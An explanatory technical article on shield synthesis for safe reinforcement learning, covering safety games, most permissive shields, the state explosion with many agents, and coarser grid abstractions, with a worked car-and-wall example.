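# Scaling shield synthesis through abstraction, composition and decentralization

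## What a shield is and why computing one becomes infeasible

A shield is a safety filter for a program that learns by trial and error. For every state the program may be in, the shield allows the safe actions and blocks the rest. A computer works out the shield in advance from a model of the program's surroundings and an exact safety requirement. This takes seconds for a small system but soon becomes infeasible as the system grows, because each additional variable or robot multiplies the number of states to check.

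In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it arrives at a policy, a rule for picking actions that maximizes its reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set S of states, a set of actions, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them cause damage. Designers can penalize a crash, but the agent receives the penalty only after the crash. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even after training, penalties give no guarantee that the agent will never choose an unsafe action.

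*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. The idea came from a 2015 paper in which Bloem and others attached a shield to a reactive system, meaning one that constantly interacts with its environment, such as a machine controller. Supervisory control theory, which dates back to the 1980s, already used a high-level controller to switch off certain actions of a lower-level one. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed that the shield handle what designers can specify exactly, while the agent learns the rest, such as how a heater's energy use depends on the amount of water in its tank. The model behind the shield can therefore be coarse, as long as it covers what matters for safety.

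### The safety game

An absolute guarantee does not require probabilities. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) derives from the MDP an induced transition system that contains the step (s, a, s′) exactly when P(s, a, s′) > 0. This system represents a gust that blows a drone off course once in a million flights the same way as one that does so every second flight.

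The environment then becomes the agent's opponent in a safety game. The agent picks an action, the environment picks one of the outcomes the model permits, and this repeats forever. The agent wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a drone flies over a grid of city blocks while a southwest wind may push it off course. From cell 4A it can fly north or east, but either way the wind can carry it into cell 5B, which is a building. 4A is therefore a losing cell even though the drone has not crashed yet, and so is any cell from which the wind can force the drone into 4A.

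This worst-case view can be too strict, because improbable events count as much as likely ones. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at or below a threshold. The horizon h usually has to be finite, because an event with a small probability at every step will happen eventually. A guarantee that holds whatever the environment does still requires solving the worst-case game.

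In the simplest case, the safety requirement is a set of safe states. Other requirements depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-liter hot-water tank that must neither run dry nor overflow. To limit wear, the inflow valve must also stay in position for at least three seconds after opening or closing. Whether the valve may close therefore depends on when it opened, which cannot be determined from the water level.

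Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary propositional logic: X p means that p holds at the next step, and G p means that p holds at every step from now on. With one step per second, the rule for a valve that has just closed reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

A known procedure translates a safety formula of this kind into an automaton, a finite machine that processes the run step by step and records in its state the past information needed to check the requirement (here, how long ago the valve moved). A violation puts the automaton into an error state. Each state of the resulting product game pairs a state of the environment model with a state of the automaton. A pair is unsafe if the automaton is in the error state, so the rule about time can again be expressed as a set of safe states.

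The product game for the tank has 602 states. One is the error state. Another, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, represents every situation in which the environment has done something the model excludes, and it counts as a win for the agent. This convention keeps the game solvable, but it means that the shield guarantees safety only while the environment behaves as modeled. If the model limits the inflow to 2 liters per second and the real pipe delivers 3, the tank can overflow even with the shield in place.

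### Removing the lost states

To solve the game, an algorithm starts with all safe states and strikes out, round by round, those in which the agent has no safe action left. If φ is the set of safe states, the rounds are

W₀ = φ,
Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : some action in s has all its possible outcomes in Wᵢ }.

The algorithm reaches a fixed point when a round removes no states. The remaining states form the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can keep the system safe forever, whatever the environment does. In each state of W, the shield allows every action whose possible outcomes all lie in W.

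The algorithm's running time is linear in the size of the game graph because it processes each transition at most once. When it removes a state, it goes through the transitions that lead to that state and removes the actions they belong to. If this leaves another state with no actions, the algorithm removes that state too.

A small game shows the whole procedure. A car is at distance d from a wall, with d from 1 to 4, and moves at speed v, which is 0, 1 or 2. At each step the agent brakes, holds or accelerates, which changes v by −1, 0 or +1, except that braking at 0 and accelerating at 2 have no effect. Then d falls by the new v, and the car crashes if d is now 0 or less. There are 4 × 3 = 12 non-crash states. Each action has a single outcome, so the environment has no choices to make.

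Take the state (1, 2), one unit from the wall at full speed. Braking brings the speed down to 1 and the distance to 0, which is a crash, and the other two actions are worse. The state is safe now but lost, and the first round removes it. All other states survive this round. From (2, 2), for example, braking leads to (1, 1), and braking again leads to (1, 0), where the car stands still in front of the wall. In the second round (1, 2) counts as forbidden. The car can get there from (3, 1) by accelerating and from (3, 2) by holding or accelerating, but in both states it can also brake and stay clear. The second round therefore removes nothing, and 11 of the 12 states win. The shield allows these actions:

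| | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4 | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate |
| d = 3 | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| d = 2 | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| d = 1 | brake, hold | brake | (lost) |

The rows add up to 9 + 6 + 6 + 3 = 24 allowed state-action pairs, out of 33 in the winning states. Six of the nine blocked pairs crash the car at once. The other three, at distance 3, lead to (1, 2), where no action can prevent a crash on the next step. A filter that checked only the next state would allow these three. The shield for the water tank looks ahead in the same way, forbidding opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 liters can flow in and possibly nothing flows out.

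### Why there is one most permissive shield

A rule that allows only braking is also a safe shield for the car, but it allows just 11 pairs, compared with the table's 24, and is of little use if the car has to travel. Among all shields for a given game, one always allows the most actions in every state. Brorholt and colleagues obtain it by taking the union of all the shields, so an action is allowed in a state if at least one shield allows it there.

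This union is itself a shield. If some shield allows action a in a winning state s, that shield can keep the system safe after every outcome of a, so all those outcomes lie in the winning region. This holds for every action in the union, so a run that follows different shields at different steps still never leaves the winning region. The most permissive shield is also unique, because two such shields would each have to contain the other.

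This is peculiar to safety requirements. Suppose that the car must also park at some point. For every finite delay, some winning strategy lets the car wait that long before parking. A rule that permitted all these delays would also let the car wait for ever and never park. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) generalised this to parity games, a class that can express every such requirement with finite memory. If a parity game has a biggest winning strategy, then it is in essence a safety game, and the strategy is to stay inside the winning region. Bernet and colleagues see this as one reason why the theory of controller synthesis concentrates on safety.

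A shield is "most permissive" only relative to a model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, one can construct an MDP that agrees with the model and with everything observed so far, and in which the action brings a non-zero probability of a violation no matter what the agent does later. No correct shield with the same information could have allowed the action, so their shield interferes as little as possible. The real environment may be more benign than that MDP, in which case the shield has blocked a harmless action.

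### Masking and replacing

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In masking, also called preemptive shielding or pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In replacement, also called post-posed shielding or post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Both methods use the same winning region. For a car in state (3, 1), masking would let the agent choose only "brake" or "hold". Under replacement, the agent could choose "accelerate", but the shield would execute "brake" or "hold" instead.

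Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. Replacement works with any agent, even one whose policy can no longer be changed. However, it complicates learning, because the agent picks one action but receives the reward for the different action that the environment executes. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the action the agent picked or crediting it with the reward of its substitute. With either scheme, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

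The agent can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield executes the first safe action. In one of their experiments, a robot on a 15 by 9 grid had to avoid walls and a moving opponent. The robot found the optimal path only when it ranked three actions and received no punishment. With a single action, or with punishments, it settled on a worse path.

With either method, an MDP with a fixed shield is still an MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges here, provided it has access to the shield's state when the shield needs memory. Shields often speed up learning too. In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The shields for the grid worlds, the driving simulation and the water tank each took two seconds or less to compute.

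### How fast the game grows

Those games were small. Solving a safety game takes time linear in the size of the game graph, but larger games are difficult because that size is exponential in the number of variables and agents the designer specifies.

In an example with n robots on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each robot has five actions, one for each direction and one for waiting. Whether two robots are about to collide depends on where both are and what both do. A joint shield, which decides on the actions of all robots together, therefore works with joint states (a cell for every robot) and joint actions (an action for every robot). There are 100ⁿ joint states and 5ⁿ joint actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes both spaces as exponential in the number of agents.

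| Robots | Joint states | Joint actions | State-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 4 | 100 million | 625 | 62.5 billion |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 9,765,625 | about 10²⁷ |

A computer that handles a billion pairs per second needs a quarter of a millisecond for one pass through the game with two robots, about a minute with four, and some 31 billion years with ten. Memory runs out as well. Just recording the winning region, at one bit per joint state, takes 12.5 megabytes for four robots and 12.5 exabytes for ten. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle billions of states, which on this grid means four robots, perhaps five.

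Simple ways to reduce the number of states have limited effect. If the robots are interchangeable, only the set of occupied cells matters, but ten robots can still occupy 17 trillion different sets of cells. Designers can leave out variables that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, but positions and speeds remain. A more powerful method avoids listing states one by one. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, graphs of yes-or-no tests on the variables, which can describe a huge set in little space if the set is regular enough. In its experiments, this symbolic method performed best overall, while a method that lists all states beat the existing tools only on small formulas. But in the worst case, the diagrams grow exponentially too.

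In practice, computing a shield can become infeasible with only five variables. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a joint shield for three cars in a row, using three speeds and two distances as variables, and gave up after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. When they lowered the largest permitted distance from 200 to 50, which left about a sixteenth of the combinations of distances, the computation took 78 minutes.

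The number of environment states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If k variables have m values each, there are mᵏ states, and every new agent adds more variables. Coarser models reduce this number by merging states. Shields that each cover one region, and local shields computed from what a single agent observes, reduce it by leaving most variables out of each game.

The number of joint actions in each state grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state, and a coarser grid reduces only the number of states. A shield for one region has fewer joint actions to consider, as long as few agents are in the region at once. Local shields avoid joint actions altogether if each is computed from a model of one agent's own actions. Splitting a finished joint shield into local ones lets the agents run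 without communicating, but the joint shield must still be computed first.

The automaton states come from the safety requirement, and there can be many of them even for one robot in a small room. A plain rule such as "never touch a wall" needs only one automaton state besides the error state. For the LTL formulas that Zhu and colleagues study, the number of states can in the worst case be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, 2 to the power 2ᵏ exceeds four billion at k = 5. Combining several small rules can also produce a large automaton, because their state counts multiply. Ten timing rules with four states each can produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, each of which pairs with every state of the environment. Computing a separate shield for each rule replaces this one game with ten games that have four automaton states each. However, the ten shields must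 then have at least one allowed action in common in every state the system can reach, which computing them separately does not ensure.

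## Two costs of scaling: forbidden safe actions and weaker guarantees

Designers who cannot compute the most permissive shield for the full game have to use one that is easier to compute. It may forbid safe actions. Its safety proof may also rest on assumptions not required for the full game, so that the shield fails in situations where the full-game shield would not. Many scaling techniques have both drawbacks.

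### Measuring conservatism

Let A\*(s) be the set of actions that the most permissive shield allows in a winning state s, and A(s) the set that a cheaper but sound shield allows there. A(s) is empty if the cheaper shield gives up the state altogether. The most permissive shield contains every sound shield, so A(s) is always a subset of A\*(s). The conservatism of the cheaper shield is the difference:

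{ (s, a) : a is in A\*(s) but not in A(s) }.

The same baseline applies to masking and replacement shields, since *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both from one maximally permissive strategy. But the baseline depends on the model, so the most permissive shield for a coarse model can still block many actions that are safe in a detailed model. Measuring that loss requires A\* for the detailed model, whose game is usually infeasible to solve, so exact figures tend to exist only for small instances.

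Even with A\* available, the result depends on what one counts. In the car-and-wall game, for example, one stricter shield treats speed 2 as unsafe and another treats distance 1 as unsafe. The last column of the table gives the number of steps a car needs to go from a standstill at distance 4 to a stop at distance 1.

| Shield | Winning states kept | Allowed pairs | Average share of actions left | Steps to stop at distance 1 |
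|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most permissive | 11 | 24 | 73% | 4 |
| No speed 2 | 8 | 18 | 75% | 4 |
| No distance 1 | 8 | 15 | 63% | impossible |

The strictest way to compare shields is by inclusion. A shield that allows everything another allows, and more, is less conservative by any measure. Neither of the two stricter shields includes the other, because only the first lets the car brake at (1, 1) and only the second lets it brake at (3, 2). Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, order shields by the sets of policies they leave unchanged. This order leaves many pairs unranked, whereas a numerical score ranks all of them.

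The two are tied on lost winning states, at three each. Forbidding distance 1 directly removes only (1, 0) and (1, 1), but it also removes (2, 2) indirectly, because a car there can only brake into (1, 1).

The third measure is the fraction of available actions that an agent's mask allows in a given state. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines it for each agent and each state. Its average over states can be misleading. For example, the shield without speed 2 has a higher average than the most permissive shield because it excludes two states in which the car could only brake.

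Ranking by lost reward gives yet another order. Banning speed 2 loses no reward on any task for a car that starts from a standstill, because the car could never have reached speed 2 safely on this short track and so never encounters any of the six lost pairs. Banning distance 1 makes it impossible to park at the wall.

A large mask can also exclude the most useful action. In an example from Adalat and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1, only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). If the shields let agent 1 choose freely and restrict agent 2 to 0, they allow 100% of agent 1's actions and 50% of agent 2's, and the team can still play (1, 0). If they instead restrict agent 1 to 0 and let agent 2 choose freely, the percentages are swapped, but the team can no longer play (1, 0). Adalat and colleagues therefore choose between shields by the reward the team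 earns, and they note that a stricter shield sometimes makes coordination easier to learn.

Low reward is poor evidence that a shield forbids safe actions, because reward also depends on how well the agent copes with being shielded. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) tested a navigation robot whose policy received no data from the laser distance sensors, although the shield did. Without a shield, the robot reached its goal in 22% of runs and collided in 78%. With a collision shield, it no longer collided, but it reached its goal in only 40% of runs because it often moved back and forth until time ran out. Adding a second rule, which forbade repeating a recent action in the same place, raised success to 47%, even though the two rules together allow fewer actions than the first alone. The collision rule itself is better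 evidence that the shield forbids safe actions, since it rules out every right turn, however slight, once an obstacle is close enough for the sharpest right turn to hit it.

All four measures describe a loss relative to a better shield. If the requirement tolerates some probability of failure, there may be no single best shield to compare with. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state model. A fair coin sends the agent to one of two states, each of which offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the agent must fail with probability at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the two states meets this requirement, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. The shield observes only the state that the coin selected. If it allows both fatal actions, it is unsafe, and if it blocks either, it interferes with a policy that meets the requirement. At best,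 a shield allows so many policies that allowing any other would make it unsafe. There are generally many such shields, and none allows every policy that another allows.

### When no shield is left

If the method that needs less computation rules out the initial state, the requirement is unrealizable and the designer gets no shield. This happens to a car that starts at (2, 2) when distance 1 counts as unsafe, although the most permissive shield would let it brake.

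A method may therefore report that no shield exists even when the real system is controllable. In a warehouse simulation by Adalat and colleagues, one robot could block another that was carrying a requested shelf, and both had to make compatible moves in the same step to clear the way. A local shield that had to be safe whatever the other robot did could have no allowed action, while shields that relied on guarantees about the other robot's behavior did exist.

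A designer learns little from the verdict "unrealizable" alone. Solving the game also yields a winning strategy for the environment, but this is often an automaton too large to read. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for a short series of environment moves that forces a violation. In one example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the system answers with an integer y. If x is below 2, y must be above 1 in the next step. If x is 2 or more, y must be below x in the same step. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the system must violate a requirement at the second step because no integer is both above 1 and below 2.

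This explanation is unconditional, because the moves work whatever the system does. In a conditional explanation, the environment sees the system's earlier moves before it chooses the next one. To find an unconditional explanation of length k, a program writes out one copy of the requirement per step, φ₀ to φₖ₋₁, and asks a solver whether

∃x₀, …, xₖ₋₁ ∀y₀, …, yₖ₋₁ : ¬(φ₀ ∧ … ∧ φₖ₋₁).

For a conditional explanation, the quantifiers alternate, as in ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁. The program tries k = 1 first and then larger values, so it finds a shortest explanation of the chosen kind.

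Any explanation it finds proves that the requirement is unrealizable. If it finds no unconditional one, the requirement may still be unrealizable, because the environment may have to react to win. Every unrealizable safety requirement has a conditional explanation of some length, but finding it can take a long time. Rodríguez and colleagues tested two versions of each of eight industrial benchmarks. With their faster encoding, searching for unconditional explanations of up to 100 steps took 8 to 14 seconds, after at most about 7 seconds of preparation. Searching for conditional explanations of up to 10 steps took 6 to 89 minutes, and half of the searches up to 20 steps produced no result.

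In their drone example, wind makes the collision shield unrealizable. An unconditional explanation shows that the modeled wind can push the drone into an obstacle no matter how it flies. In a conditional explanation, the drone recovers from a first gust, but the wind then reverses and drives it into an obstacle. If real wind never changes so abruptly, the designer can exclude such reversals from the model and may then obtain a shield, but that shield is safe only as long as the wind behaves as assumed.

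### How a guarantee weakens

The joint shield guarantees that no violation ever occurs if every action taken is allowed and the environment does only what the model permits. Another shield's guarantee is weaker if it depends on a further assumption or ensures less, such as safety only for a limited time or only with a certain probability.

Every shield relies on a model that covers all real behavior, but simplifying the model can make this harder to ensure. Kim and colleagues proved that their shield could always find an allowed action, yet with both rules active, the robot with the blind policy still collided in about 1% of runs. They attribute these collisions to the shield's incomplete view of the surroundings and say that more laser sensors would prevent them. Merging states does not create this problem as long as the smaller model keeps all the behavior of the original, but the shield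 can then forbid some safe actions.

A guarantee may also hold only if other agents comply. The safety proof by Adalat and colleagues assumes every joint action stays within the certified masks. In their two-agent example, agent 1 may play action 1 only because agent 2's shield restricts agent 2 to action 0. If agent 2 loses its shield, agent 1 can obey its own shield at every step and still take part in a violation.

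Shields that exchange messages while running also depend on the network. Suppose two robots' shields agree by radio which robot enters a crossing first. If a message gets lost, both shields may let their robots enter. The designer can restore safety by making each robot wait for a confirmation, but then a radio failure keeps the robots out of the crossing even when it is free.

Some guarantees extend only k steps ahead. With k = 1, the shield checks only whether the next state is safe, so it lets a car at (3, 1) accelerate into (1, 2). This move satisfies the one-step guarantee because (1, 2) is not a crash, but every action from there leads to one.

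How far ahead a shield must look depends on the system. A car at speed v that brakes at every step still travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 units before it stops. With a top speed of 2, looking two steps ahead is enough. With a top speed of 10, the car needs up to 45 units to stop, and a shield that looks nine steps ahead still lets it reach distance 45 at speed 10, where a crash is unavoidable. Looking ten steps ahead is enough, because by then the car either has crashed or can stand still forever. A limited look-ahead therefore gives a full guarantee only with a proof that any danger appears within k steps.

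Finally, a guarantee may hold only with some probability. Suppose a shield keeps each step safe with probability 0.999. If the steps are independent, the probability of getting through 1,000 of them is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

For the probability of staying safe over the same 1,000 steps to reach 0.99, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000. If the steps are not independent, the sum of their risks is still an upper bound on the probability of failure, but with a risk of 0.001 per step that bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which gives no guarantee.

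Shields that apply a threshold afresh in every state have a similar problem. In a model by Heck and colleagues, the agent passes through two states in which it can choose between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk of failure. In a third state, a 10% risk is unavoidable. Suppose the shield allows an action if the agent can take it and still keep its risk from that state onward at or below 0.2. It allows the first risky action, since an agent that then chooses the harmless action fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. It allows the second for the same reason, because the shield counts only future risk. An agent that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. To limit the total risk, a shield has to track the risks already taken or forbid more actions from the start.

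In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agent still fell in a few times during training, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout. Such a shield can be a sensible choice where no strategy removes the risk entirely, but it does not rule out every violation.

An evaluation of any technique that makes shields easier to compute should therefore establish which safe behavior it loses and which new premise its safety proof needs. Banning speed 2 loses six state-action pairs and needs no new premise. Excluding wind reversals may make an unrealizable requirement realizable, but it adds a premise about the weather. The one-step shield forbids no safe actions, but it guarantees safety for only one step. Binary decision diagrams forbid no safe actions and leave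 the guarantee unchanged, because they only store the same game more compactly.

### Why zero observed violations do not establish a guarantee

Experiments can reveal a missing premise but cannot rule one out. Kim and colleagues ran several versions of their shield for 500 episodes each and counted the episodes in which it found no allowed action. One version, which stored the last 100 steps and sorted the robot's actions into 30 classes, found an allowed action every time. A formal check still showed that in some situations it has no allowed action. In principle, a robot that stays in one place for 100 steps can use up all 30 classes.

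The absence of failures in 500 episodes could be due to chance. If the true failure rate were 0.6% per episode and the episodes were independent, 500 episodes would still pass without a failure about one time in 20. Running more episodes lowers this probability but never brings it to zero.

The episodes also reflect only the policy that produced them. If a car's policy always holds its speed at (3, 1), the car will never crash under the one-step shield, even in a million runs. But if its designers later retrain the policy to arrive sooner, it may try to accelerate at (3, 1), and the same shield will allow it. A sound shield's guarantee covers every policy, including the retrained one.

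## Shields computed on a coarser model of the state space

A drone's position and speed are real numbers, so its safety game has infinitely many states and no algorithm can enumerate them. A designer can still compute a shield by dividing the state space into finitely many boxes and solving a game in which each box is a single state. The same method shrinks a game that is finite but too large. The shield is sound if the game over boxes includes every transition the real system can make. It is usually more conservative than the most permissive shield, because it must allow the same actions everywhere in a box.

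### The game between boxes

For a system with k variables, the designer picks a width for each variable, which divides the state space into k-dimensional boxes. Every state lies in exactly one of them. A box counts as safe only if all the states in it are safe. An action a leads from box C to box C′ if it can take at least one state in C to at least one state in C′:

C –a→ C′ exactly when there are s in C and s′ in C′ such that a can lead from s to s′.

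Even if only one corner of C can reach C′, the environment may choose the transition to C′ whenever the system is in C. Since there are finitely many boxes, the round-by-round algorithm for safety games works unchanged, starting from the safe boxes. While the system runs, the shield looks up the box that contains the current state and allows the actions that the game allows there.

To see why this is sound, suppose a state s lies in a winning box C, the shield allows action a there, and a can lead from s to a state s′ in box C′. The game then contains a transition from C to C′ under a. The shield allows a in C only if all such transitions end in winning boxes, so C′ is a winning box. Winning boxes contain only safe states and have at least one allowed action, so s′ is safe and the same argument applies to the next step. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning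 for Hybrid Systems*, state this result for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a ball that flies and bounces.

The proof requires only that the game include every real transition. Extra transitions do not endanger safety, because they give the environment moves it lacks in reality, and a shield that wins against this stronger opponent also wins against the real one. But each extra transition may force the shield to block a safe action.

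### The car-and-wall game with merged distances

Suppose the designer of the car-and-wall game merges distances 1 and 2 into "near" and distances 3 and 4 into "far", and keeps the three speeds. This gives 6 boxes instead of 12 states. A near car that moves at speed 1 ends up either at distance 1 or in the wall, depending on where in the box it started. Because a crash is possible, the shield blocks the move. A near car at speed 2 can at best brake to speed 1, so its box is lost. A far car that moves at speed 2 can land in this lost box, so the shield blocks that move too.

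| | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| far (d = 3 or 4) | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| near (d = 1 or 2) | brake, hold | brake | (lost) |

The five winning boxes contain 10 of the 11 winning states. Their nine allowed actions apply to two states each, which makes 18 of the 24 allowed pairs. The missing state is (2, 2). The car could still brake in time there, but the state shares a box with (1, 2), where it could not. At distance 2, the shield also blocks accelerating from a standstill and holding speed 1. At distance 4, it blocks accelerating at speed 1, and both holding and accelerating at speed 2. Every safe move into distance 1 from further out is among the six missing pairs, so a car that starts at distance 2 or more can never park at distance 1.

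A better grid merges only distances 2 and 3. It has 9 boxes, and its shield allows all 24 pairs. This merge loses nothing because the most permissive shield allows the same actions at both distances. More generally, a grid loses nothing if the most permissive shield allows the same actions in all the states of each box. Every box in the winning region then has an action that keeps all its states in the winning region, so no round removes it. How conservative a grid is therefore depends on where its edges lie as well as on the number of boxes, but placing the edges perfectly requires knowing the most permissive shield.

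### Errors that build up over several steps

The game does not record where in its box the system is, and this uncertainty can grow with every step. Suppose a drone uses 1% of its battery per step and has to get home before the charge reaches 0, and the grid divides the charge into boxes 10 percentage points wide. A drone at 90% drops to 89%, which is in the next box down. The game records only that the charge is now between 80% and 90%, so it could be 80%, and the next step could take it to 79%, another box down. In the game, the drone can therefore lose a whole box per step, and the lowest box counts as unsafe because it contains 0. At 90%, the drone has to stay within 8 steps of home, although it could fly for 89. Boxes 5 points wide raise the limit to 17 steps, boxes 2 points wide to 44, and boxes 1 point wide to the full 89.

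This effect can remove every box. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a point circles the origin at a constant distance and a disc-shaped obstacle lies in the middle. The grid has 16 square boxes, and the algorithm first removes those that touch the obstacle. It then repeatedly removes any box containing a point whose next position lies in a removed box. After a few rounds no box is left, and the requirement looks unrealizable even though any point outside the disc is safe forever.

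### The price of a finer grid

Cutting every box in half along each of the k variables never removes an allowed action, because the pieces of a winning box can keep using that box's actions. But it multiplies the number of boxes by 2ᵏ. In the 2023 experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, halving the width increased the number of boxes from 900,000 to 3.6 million for a bouncing ball, which has two variables. For a car following another car, which has three variables (the two speeds and the distance), the number rose from 190,000 to 1.5 million. On the coarser car grid, the initial state was not in a winning box. The finer grid produced a shield, but the computation took between 13 and 36 minutes, compared with less than 2 minutes for the coarser grid. A drone with three position and three velocity variables would need 10¹² boxes at 100 intervals per variable, and halving the widths would multiply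 this by 64.

Leaving out a variable that does not affect safety reduces the number of boxes more than any change in interval width, and the workflow in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* starts with this step. In the cart-pole problem, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the equations of motion, the pole's movement depends on the force applied to the cart but not on the cart's position or speed. A shield that only has to keep the pole upright can therefore ignore the cart's position and speed without losing any safe action. With 30 intervals per variable, this leaves 900 boxes instead of 810,000.

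### Finding the successors of a box

To build the game, a program must find the successors of every box under every action, but each box contains infinitely many states. For general hybrid systems, no algorithm can always decide whether one box can reach another. Set-based reachability tools instead compute a set that contains every possible outcome but may be too large. The program counts every box that this set touches as a successor. The game may then have extra transitions but has no missing ones, so the shield is sound.

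Sampling takes much less computation. The program takes n evenly spaced values of each of the k variables, which gives nᵏ states per box, simulates the action from each of these states, and lists the boxes where the simulations end. Brorholt and colleagues introduced this way of computing shields in 2023 and likened it to what Oded Maler called the "barbaric method". They compared it with the set-based tool JuliaReach on a game in which a player has to keep a ball bouncing. The player may hit the ball every 0.1 seconds, but a hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 meters up. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce, and the player loses if the ball is practically on the ground and moving at most 1 meter per second.

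| Boxes | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 4 samples per box | 1 min 50 s | shield, but testing found a violation |
| 900,000 | 16 samples per box | 2 min 14 s | shield, no violation in testing |
| 3.6 million | 16 samples per box | 19 min | shield, no violation in testing |
| 3.6 million | sets, time step 0.002 s | 24 h 30 min | initial state lost |
| 3.6 million | sets, time step 0.001 s | 41 h 5 min | sound shield |

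JuliaReach had to process about 7 million box-action pairs. For each pair, it divided the 0.1 seconds into short time steps and enclosed the ball's motion during each one. With steps of 0.002 seconds, the enclosing sets grew so large that the initial state could no longer be shown to be safe. On the grid of 900,000 boxes, the tool could not establish that a shield exists. Set-based methods can thus add conservatism beyond that caused by the grid. The ball is also an easy case for them, since its equations of motion are linear.

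With sampling, the soundness proof fails at the step from s to s′. If no simulation from the box of s ended in the box of s′, the game lacks this transition, and the shield may allow an action that leads into a lost box. To measure how often transitions are missing, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states and simulated one random action from each. With 3 values per variable and boxes no wider than 1, the game contained the actual transition more than 99% of the time. But a run of 120 seconds has 1,200 steps, so an error rate of 1% would mean about 12 missing transitions per run, although most of these would not lead to a lost box.

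They also tested each shield directly for a million episodes with an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent may rarely choose actions that the shield has to block. For each shield that had no violations, the random agent's failure rate is below about 5 in a million episodes, with 99% confidence. This bound does not apply to other agents.

Missing transitions also make a shield more permissive, and some shields exist only because of them. For a voltage converter on a grid of 310,000 boxes, the program found a shield when it sampled 2 values per variable, but with 3 or 4 values the initial state no longer counted as safe. The complete game contains every transition that any sampling finds, so the initial state is not safe there either, and this grid has no shield that the soundness proof covers. Yet the shield from 2 values had no violations in its million test episodes. Possibly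 the transitions it lacked were mostly ones that the real converter never takes in succession, so omitting them made the shield less conservative without making it unsafe, but sampling alone is not enough to distinguish such transitions from dangerous ones.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the method for models written in the language of Uppaal, a verification program. The 2023 version treated random effects as additional variables and sampled them systematically, which required a hand-written program for each model. The new tool draws random outcomes during simulation, up to 20 times per sampled state in the experiments, so it can miss rare outcomes. It found shields for four systems, and the largest, with 1.43 million boxes, took under four minutes. In 10,000 test runs of each, no violation occurred.

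Uppaal Coshy's treatment of omitted variables can also make a shield unsound. The tool sets each omitted variable to its initial value in every simulation, so the game lacks any behavior that occurs only at other values. A sound game would let the variable take any value it can have in reality. Using the initial value is harmless if the variable always has that value when the agent acts, like a clock that restarts at every decision, or if the variable only tracks costs.

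A grid covers only a bounded range of states, but in the model a ball can move faster than the highest speed on the grid. If the designer declares all states outside the grid safe, the shield is more permissive, but its guarantee depends on that assumption. Declaring them unsafe avoids the assumption, but the shield then forbids hitting a ball that is already fast.

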